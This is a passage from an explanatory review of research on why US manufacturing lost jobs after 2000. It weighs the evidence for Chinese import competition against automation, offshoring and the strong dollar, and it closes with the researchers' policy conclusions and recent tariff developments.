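All these studies estimate relative effects. They measure how much worse the more exposed zones or industries did than the less exposed ones, so they don't capture anything that affected every zone or industry equally.

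In a hypothetical country with two towns of 10,000 factory workers each, Chinese imports compete only with the first town's products. The first town loses 2,000 more jobs than the second in each of three cases, but the national loss differs. If the imports have no effect on the second town, the country loses 2,000 jobs. If cheap Chinese parts also let factories in each town employ 1,000 more people than they otherwise would, the first town loses 1,000 jobs, the second gains 1,000, and the national loss is zero. If instead each town loses another 500 jobs to a general fall in spending, the national loss is 3,000.

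Autor and colleagues acknowledged that their national figure assumes an absolute effect as well as a relative one, and they justified this by pointing to the trade imbalance. In their model, if trade were balanced, jobs lost to imports would reappear in industries that export to China. But in the 2000s China's trade surplus and the US trade deficit each averaged 5 percent of the country's own GDP, so export industries did not expand enough to compensate. The imbalance makes a national loss plausible but does not establish its size. Pierce and Schott were more cautious and stated that their method could not show what share of all lost jobs was due to PNTR.

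### Objections to the estimates

Scott Winship of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, built his critique, *You Autor Know* (2025), around this distinction. He cites work by Ildikó Magyari, who compared companies instead of places. Between 1997 and 2007, companies more exposed to Chinese imports increased their manufacturing employment relative to others, because cheaper inputs cut their costs and they shifted jobs to product lines that faced less competition. Some of those jobs may have been added in less exposed commuting zones, and a comparison between zones would count them as part of the harm to the more exposed zones.

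Winship also points to exports. Robert Feenstra, Hong Ma and Yuan Xu found that jobs created by growing American exports largely offset the jobs lost to Chinese imports, though the estimates were imprecise. But they counted exports to the whole world, and much of the growth in those exports might have happened without the China shock. When Autor and colleagues subtracted US exports to China from imports, the effect of a $1,000 rise in exposure fell by about a quarter, from 0.60 to 0.45 points.

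Several economists have re-estimated the original result and found smaller effects. Kirill Borusyak, Peter Hull and Xavier Jaravel improved the method, which reduced the estimate by 55 percent, according to Winship. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues used only 1997 to 2007, because the data on business establishments are better in years with an economic census, and found an effect 58 percent smaller. If the true effect were 55 percent smaller than the 2013 estimate, the same arithmetic would give about 440,000 factory jobs lost from 2000 to 2007, or about 12 percent of the decline, instead of 982,000. These corrections do not apply to Pierce and Schott's results, which come from a different comparison.

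Another objection is that some of the jobs might have disappeared even if China had not become a major exporter. Americans might have bought more from Vietnam or Mexico, or manufacturers might have automated faster, and fewer jobs would then have survived than the estimates imply. The objection is reasonable, and no comparison between American regions can settle it. It matters most for judging whether keeping China out would have saved the jobs.

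Winship's claim that the China shock left no obvious break in the data is weaker. He calculates that manufacturing's share of the working-age population fell by 1.9 percent a year from 1969 to 1999 and by 2.0 percent a year from 1999 to 2019. But the second period combines the collapse of the 2000s with the partial recovery of the 2010s. Also, while the share fell steadily before 2000, the number of manufacturing jobs stayed roughly stable.

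Researchers agree more about how Chinese imports affected factory jobs than about how they affected the rest of the economy. Three teams in the CSIS review found that the imports reduced manufacturing employment in exposed areas before 2010. Bloom's team found that new service jobs, mostly in well-educated coastal regions, made up for the losses. Zhi Wang and colleagues, who separated imported parts from finished goods, found net gains even in the areas that lost the most factory jobs. Since these studies also compare regions, their national totals have the same problem as those of Autor and colleagues.

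### Two tests of technology

In the 2013 paper, Autor and colleagues ran a simple check for the effect of automation. They measured how many of each zone's workers did routine jobs that computers can easily take over, such as repetitive assembly or bookkeeping. Zones with more routine work lost more factory employment, but accounting for this hardly changed the estimated effect of imports.

In *Untangling Trade and Technology* (2015), the same three economists compared the effects of trade and technology in more detail. The zones most exposed to trade were largely different places from those with the most routine work. Trade-exposed zones lost factory jobs and had lower employment overall. In zones with much routine work, production and clerical jobs shrank, but other jobs grew and total employment changed little. By AEI's comparison, the estimated effect of trade on manufacturing was only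 15 percent smaller than in the 2013 paper, even though the 2015 paper accounted for technology more fully.

Acemoglu, Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Brendan Price tested the automation argument across industries in *Return of the Solow Paradox?* (2014). If computers were replacing factory workers, labor productivity should have grown faster in industries that invested heavily in information technology. It did, but the link largely disappeared without the computer industry. Where productivity did rise in the other technology-intensive industries, output fell and employment fell faster. Successful automation should lower costs and help a factory sell more, so falling output fits the automation argument poorly. The test covers only investment in information technology, not other kinds of automation.

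Industrial robots are another possible cause of the job losses. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found in 2020 that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the local employment rate by about 0.2 percentage points. The United States added roughly one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, so robots probably explain only a small part of the losses in that period. This estimate, too, extrapolates from differences between local areas to the whole country.

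### What happened to places and workers

In *The China shock*, a review of the research, Autor, Dorn and Hanson concluded that unemployment in exposed areas stayed high for at least a decade and that new jobs in other industries had not yet made up for the losses.

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Places versus people*, used Census Bureau records through 2019 to follow individual workers as well as commuting zones. The exposed zones never regained their factory jobs, but after 2010 they added more jobs in other industries than they had lost in factories. Many of the new jobs were in relatively low-paying services such as retail, restaurants, medical care and schools. Women, college graduates, immigrants and members of minority groups took a disproportionate share of them.

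The former factory workers mostly did not share in this recovery. They were more likely than similar workers elsewhere to stop working or to take lower-paid jobs outside manufacturing, and less likely to move to another zone. Because they stayed while new workers arrived, the share of residents with jobs fell even as the number of jobs recovered.

Pierce, Schott and Tello-Trillo (2026), in *To Find Relative Earnings Gains After the China Shock, Look Upstream*, found that workers outside manufacturing had relative earnings gains after PNTR. These workers benefited when their employers' suppliers faced Chinese competition, and over time this benefit outweighed the harm from competition in their own industries and those of their employers' customers. The gains were smaller for workers who had earned less or had spent less time with their employer. Manufacturing workers had no such gains because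 they did not benefit from competition among suppliers and suffered more when their employers' customers lost business.

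## Where the two bodies of work agree and conflict, from 2018 on

In 2018 Houseman and the team of Fort, Pierce and Schott published reviews of the factory job losses within months of each other, and each cited the other side's research. They agreed about a good deal, but disagreed most sharply about what it means when an industry's measured output rises while its employment falls.

### Which firms and plants lost the jobs

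Fort and colleagues used the Census Bureau's Longitudinal Business Database, which has tracked private nonfarm employers plant by plant since 1977. In these records, manufacturing employment fell from 17.8 million in 1977 to 11.1 million in 2012. They sorted this net loss of 6.7 million jobs by where it occurred.

| Source of the net loss, 1977–2012 | Share | Jobs (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Plant closures minus openings, within continuing firms | 63% | 4.2 million |
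| Plants that stayed open throughout | 12% | 0.8 million |
| Firm deaths minus firm births | 25% | 1.7 million |

Continuing firms account for 75 percent of the decline. This surprised the authors, who had expected trade and new technology to put more firms out of business. Most of the job losses from firms that closed came in the 2000s, when Chinese imports were surging.

The cause can't be determined from these shares, because automation and trade can both lead a surviving firm to close a plant. The firm may shut a factory whose product is threatened by cheap imports, or it may replace an old factory with a new one because that is easier than refitting the old one for automation. Fort and colleagues mention a medical manufacturer that failed to computerize production in its existing plant but succeeded in a new one.

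Simple correlations in the data suggest that both technology and trade played a role. Before 2000, plants that had bought computers were less likely to close than other plants of the same firm, while plants in industries with rising imports were more likely to close. After 2000, firms facing more competition from China were more likely to disappear.

The industry figures give more support to trade as a cause. Real value added and employment both fell in 52 percent of 473 detailed manufacturing industries between 2000 and 2007, compared with 23 percent between 1977 and 2000. Automation alone does not easily explain a fall in both. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the change, though, because a slowly growing industry is more likely to show a net gain over 23 years than over seven. It also relies on the official deflators. Offshoring bias would make the true share higher than 52 percent,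 and missed quality improvements would make it lower.

The geography of the losses also changed in 2000. From 1977 to 2000, New England, the Mid-Atlantic and the states around the Great Lakes lost 2.3 million factory jobs, while the rest of the country gained 800,000. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms were moving work to cheaper parts of the United States before moving it abroad became profitable. After 2000, every region lost factory jobs, and the South Atlantic states lost 38 percent of theirs.

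### How Houseman's work and the trade studies fit together

Houseman concluded in her 2018 paper that research pointed to trade and globalization as "the major factor" in the job losses of the 2000s. She based this on other economists' estimates, including those of Autor, Dorn and Hanson and of Pierce and Schott, because her own measurement work does not estimate trade's effect.

The China studies can estimate part of that effect without the output figures she disputes. Autor and his coauthors measured import exposure in dollars of imports per worker, and Pierce and Schott measured it from tariff schedules. Many later studies instead divide the growth in an industry's imports from China by the initial size of its American market, meaning US shipments plus imports minus exports. This calculation uses only the industry's initial output, so errors in measuring later output growth do not affect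 it.

Autor and his coauthors do use official productivity figures in one supporting argument. They attributed the import surge mainly to changes within China, partly because productivity there had grown about twice as fast as in American manufacturing. If the official figures overstate American growth, the real gap was wider and their argument is stronger.

Fort and colleagues cite the offshoring bias paper by Houseman and her coauthors. They accept that the computer industry produced the vast majority of manufacturing's growth in real value added, and they mention the mismeasured import prices in a footnote. But in their introduction they still treat rising output and falling employment as evidence that labor productivity grew faster in manufacturing than elsewhere. Houseman's calculations without computers show how much that lead depends on the computer industry.

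### Why neither review splits the losses between trade and technology

Fort, Pierce and Schott say that dividing the job losses definitively between trade and technology is "extraordinarily difficult", and Houseman cites them in making the same point. Pierce and Schott had earlier found large effects from permanent normal trade relations (PNTR) with China, which makes their refusal to give a total for trade somewhat more credible.

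Their main example is Marlin Steel, a small Baltimore company that made wire baskets for bagel shops. When Drew Greenblatt bought it in 1998, its workers used equipment from the 1950s. Chinese competition pushed it close to insolvency in 2001, and Greenblatt began automating, eventually spending $5.5 million. Marlin then hired more people, paid them more and began exporting to China. In an article excerpted in Robohub's *Keeping jobs in-country* (2014), Greenblatt said he had brought in robots to make a better product than employees could make bending each wire by hand.

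Automation added jobs at Marlin, but it may have cost jobs at other wire makers, which had to compete with both Marlin and China. If those companies laid off workers, Marlin's robots would be partly responsible, and Marlin might not have bought the robots without Chinese competition. Trade may also have made the robots cheaper, if their manufacturers bought parts in China.

The furniture study that Houseman cites, *The Case of the Disappearing Large-Employer Manufacturing Plants* (Holmes 2011), shows the same problem on a larger scale. It covers factories with at least 1,000 workers. In 1997, 12 such factories made wooden furniture, and seven of those were in a group of southeastern states centered on the Piedmont. By 2007 only one of the seven still had 1,000 workers, and it had switched to upholstery. Over the same decade, imports grew from 30 to 62 percent of the American market for wooden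 furniture.

Two very large plants survived. Sauder's in Ohio had mechanized, while Ashley's in Wisconsin had switched to importing its wooden furniture. Ashley still made upholstered furniture in Wisconsin, but a 5,000-employee plant in China cut and sewed the fabric. The two plants had about a tenth of the industry's remaining workers, many of them in management, design or marketing, so the industry's output per worker reflected both mechanization and imports.

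Holmes also describes a clearer case of mechanization. The steel plant in Gary, Indiana, employed 30,000 people in 1950 and about 5,000 some sixty years later, while its annual capacity grew from 6 million to 7.5 million tons. Because these figures are in tons, Houseman's objections to price deflators do not apply. Machines can eliminate most of the jobs in a factory, but the change at Gary took six decades, so it does little to explain why manufacturing employment fell so suddenly after 2000.

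### Rising output in the car industry

Fort and colleagues found that real value added in transportation equipment, which includes cars, rose while employment fell. They say labor-saving technology may explain this, and note that robots have widely replaced workers in car factories. They add that trade could also produce this pattern by driving out the least productive factories.

Houseman's figures for motor vehicles make the first interpretation less convincing. She calculates from Federal Reserve data that the number of vehicles produced in the United States fell by nearly 5 percent a year between 2000 and 2007, while the Bureau of Economic Analysis reported that the industry's real value added grew by about 3.5 percent a year.

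Quality adjustment is one likely reason. Since the 1960s the Bureau of Labor Statistics has asked carmakers what the improvements in each year's models cost, and it adjusts vehicle prices accordingly. Manufacturers also moved some assembly and parts production abroad, especially to Mexico and Canada, which can raise measured output per American worker.

Houseman does not specify which vehicles the vehicle count covers. If it leaves out pickups and sport utility vehicles, some of the fall may reflect a shift toward those models rather than lower production. The count also gives a basic compact and a luxury sedan equal weight.

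Houseman accepts that automation may have eliminated jobs in the car industry. She objects to calculations like Hicks and Devaraj's, which attributed 93 percent of the industry's job losses between 2000 and 2010 to productivity. The same objection weakens the inference Fort and colleagues draw from rising output. Showing that robots replaced the workers would require knowing how many hours of labor it took to build a comparable car with and without robots.

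### Was trade the major factor?

Houseman's conclusion that trade was the major factor goes further than the China estimates alone support. Autor and his coauthors attributed about a quarter of the decline in manufacturing employment to Chinese imports. Fort and colleagues cite a model of the whole economy by Lorenzo Caliendo and Fernando Parro that also gives about a quarter, for 2000 to 2007. That is a large share for one cause, but it leaves most of the losses unexplained.

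Houseman also cites evidence about the dollar. A stronger dollar makes imports cheaper for Americans and American exports more expensive for everyone else. Campbell (2017), in *Relative Prices, Hysteresis, and the Decline of American Manufacturing*, compared the US in the early 2000s with two other cases of a sharply rising currency, the US in the 1980s and Canada in the mid-2000s. He used a new exchange rate index that accounts for America's growing trade with low-price countries such as China. The dollar rose much more on this index than on the usual one. According to Houseman, Campbell estimated that this rise explains the loss of 1.5 million factory jobs between 1995 and 2008.

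Campbell also found that the jobs did not return when the dollar later fell. A company that has already paid for a factory in a cheaper country has little reason to abandon it, and its workers there may have become more productive.

Houseman also draws on research about multinational companies. Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2019), in *Multinationals, Offshoring and the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing*, found that factories owned by multinationals accounted for 41 percent of the fall in manufacturing employment between 1993 and 2011. That figure includes job losses from all causes, not just offshoring. For the effect of offshoring parts and materials, Houseman cites an estimate of 13 percent from an earlier version of the paper. She also cites Ann Harrison and Margaret McMillan, who found that offshoring had only a small net effect on multinationals' American employment because some offshoring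 led companies to hire more people at home.

These estimates overlap. A strong dollar increases imports from China, so Campbell's figure probably includes some of the jobs that Autor and his coauthors attributed to China. When a multinational moves parts production to China and ships the parts back, the same lost job can appear in both the China and offshoring estimates.

Manufacturers lost 3.4 million jobs between 2000 and 2007. The China estimate for those years is 982,000 jobs, and the offshoring estimate, at 13 percent of the total, is about 440,000. If neither overlaps with the other or with Campbell's 1.5 million, the three add up to a rough total of 2.9 million, or 86 percent of the losses. If Campbell's figure already includes all the China and offshoring losses, the total is 1.5 million, or 44 percent. Even the lower figure may be too high for these seven years, because Campbell's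 estimate covers a longer period.

Trade may therefore be the leading candidate for the largest cause researchers have identified, especially since they have found much smaller effects from automation in this period. But the evidence does not establish that trade caused more than half of the losses. Houseman also uses "trade and globalization" broadly, to include job losses from a strong dollar, and the dollar's strength may come from American financial conditions or government borrowing rather than from trade policy or foreign competition.

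Later research makes China's share of the job losses less certain. Bloom, Handley and colleagues (2024), in *The China Shock Revisited*, calculated that Chinese imports explain about 25 percent of the fall in manufacturing employment between 1997 and 2007 and concluded that China was "not the main source". Their figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier estimate of a quarter, because Autor and his coauthors counted only the import growth they attributed to Chinese supply, roughly half the total, while Bloom and colleagues counted all of it. Counting only a similar share would reduce the 2024 figure to about 12 percent.

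### Factories that became service businesses

The Census Bureau gives each establishment, or single business location, one industry code based on its main activity. If an electrical goods factory moves production abroad but keeps its designers and sales staff, the Bureau may reclassify it as a service establishment. All the jobs it had as a factory then count as manufacturing losses, even if some of its employees still work there.

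Bloom and colleagues found that establishments switching from manufacturing to other industries account for about 40 percent of the estimated effect of Chinese imports on manufacturing employment. Nearly all of these establishments had made metal products, machinery, computers or electrical goods, and most moved into wholesale trade, professional services or management. They were almost entirely in areas with many college graduates. In less educated areas that depended heavily on manufacturing, factories that stayed open cut jobs and whole firms closed.

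Some of the manufacturing jobs counted as lost in the China estimates were at establishments that stayed open, so the number of people put out of work may be smaller than the number of factory jobs lost. But Bloom and colleagues warn against assuming that the remaining jobs were merely relabeled. Establishments that switched out of manufacturing cut employment on average, and the data do not show whether their production workers stayed on or were replaced by people doing other work, such as product design.

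Nationally, manufacturing lost almost the same number of jobs through factories switching to services as it gained through switches in the other direction, so switching does not explain the national decline. The 40 percent describes a relative effect. More factories switched out of manufacturing in areas more exposed to Chinese imports than in less exposed areas.

The finding adds to Houseman's case for being careful with output per worker. Ashley's Wisconsin plant kept its classification as a wooden furniture factory after the company began importing its wooden furniture, so the plant's office staff still counted as manufacturing workers. If the Census Bureau had reclassified the plant, both its workers and its output would have left the manufacturing figures. In either case, measured productivity can change even if workers make furniture the same way as before.

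Bloom and colleagues found that about 80 percent of the manufacturing job losses linked to Chinese imports occurred at companies that were expanding in services. This fits well with the emphasis Fort and colleagues placed on surviving firms. They had found that manufacturing companies added many jobs outside manufacturing before 2000, about a third of them in professional services.

The two teams' results on firm deaths are harder to reconcile. Fort and colleagues thought the wave of firm deaths in the 2000s might plausibly reflect Chinese competition. Bloom and colleagues found that firm deaths, net of births, accounted for 65 percent of the overall decline in manufacturing employment from 1997 to 2007 but only about a quarter of the decline they linked to China. Their estimates for firm deaths are imprecise, but they suggest that something besides Chinese imports was closing many manufacturing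 firms.

### What the authors concluded about policy

Fort and colleagues thought the argument over trade and technology might be distracting researchers from the people who had lost their jobs. They wrote that few economists want to restrict trade or technology, so it would be more useful to study how displaced workers can find new work.

Houseman thought that widespread denial of manufacturing's weakness, and of globalization's contribution to its collapse, had prevented an informed debate about trade policy. She cited research in which workers who lost long-held jobs at distressed firms lost an average of 25 percent of their earnings over the long term. The harm also spreads beyond factories. About half of the labor needed to produce manufactured goods comes from outside manufacturing, and Enrico Moretti estimated that each additional factory job in a city creates 1.6 jobs in other local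 industries.

These positions are compatible, since a government can help displaced workers and also consider job losses before signing a trade agreement. But Houseman's account gives governments more reason to try to prevent a sudden collapse, because large shocks can depress a local economy for decades.

Although Houseman emphasizes trade, she has not supported broad tariffs. In Justin Lahart's April 2025 Wall Street Journal report, republished by To Vima as *How the U.S. Lost Its Place as the World's Manufacturing Powerhouse*, she favored investing in selected products such as semiconductors, for economic and military security as well as for jobs. She saw much less reason to bring back production of low-cost goods such as T-shirts.

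The company data also support a targeted approach. Fort and colleagues cite research by Pol Antràs, Fort and Felix Tintelnot, who found that American manufacturers facing more Chinese competition tended to cut jobs between 1997 and 2007, while those that increased their imports from China kept employment steady or expanded. A broad tariff protects manufacturers from competing imports but also raises the price of the parts they buy. The PBS report *Trump's tariffs are causing harm to American manufacturers instead of benefiting them* describes one manufacturer that blamed tariffs for its 2025 loss and whose workforce had fallen from a peak of 205 to 140. The Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs in February 2026, and the administration began preparing replacements.
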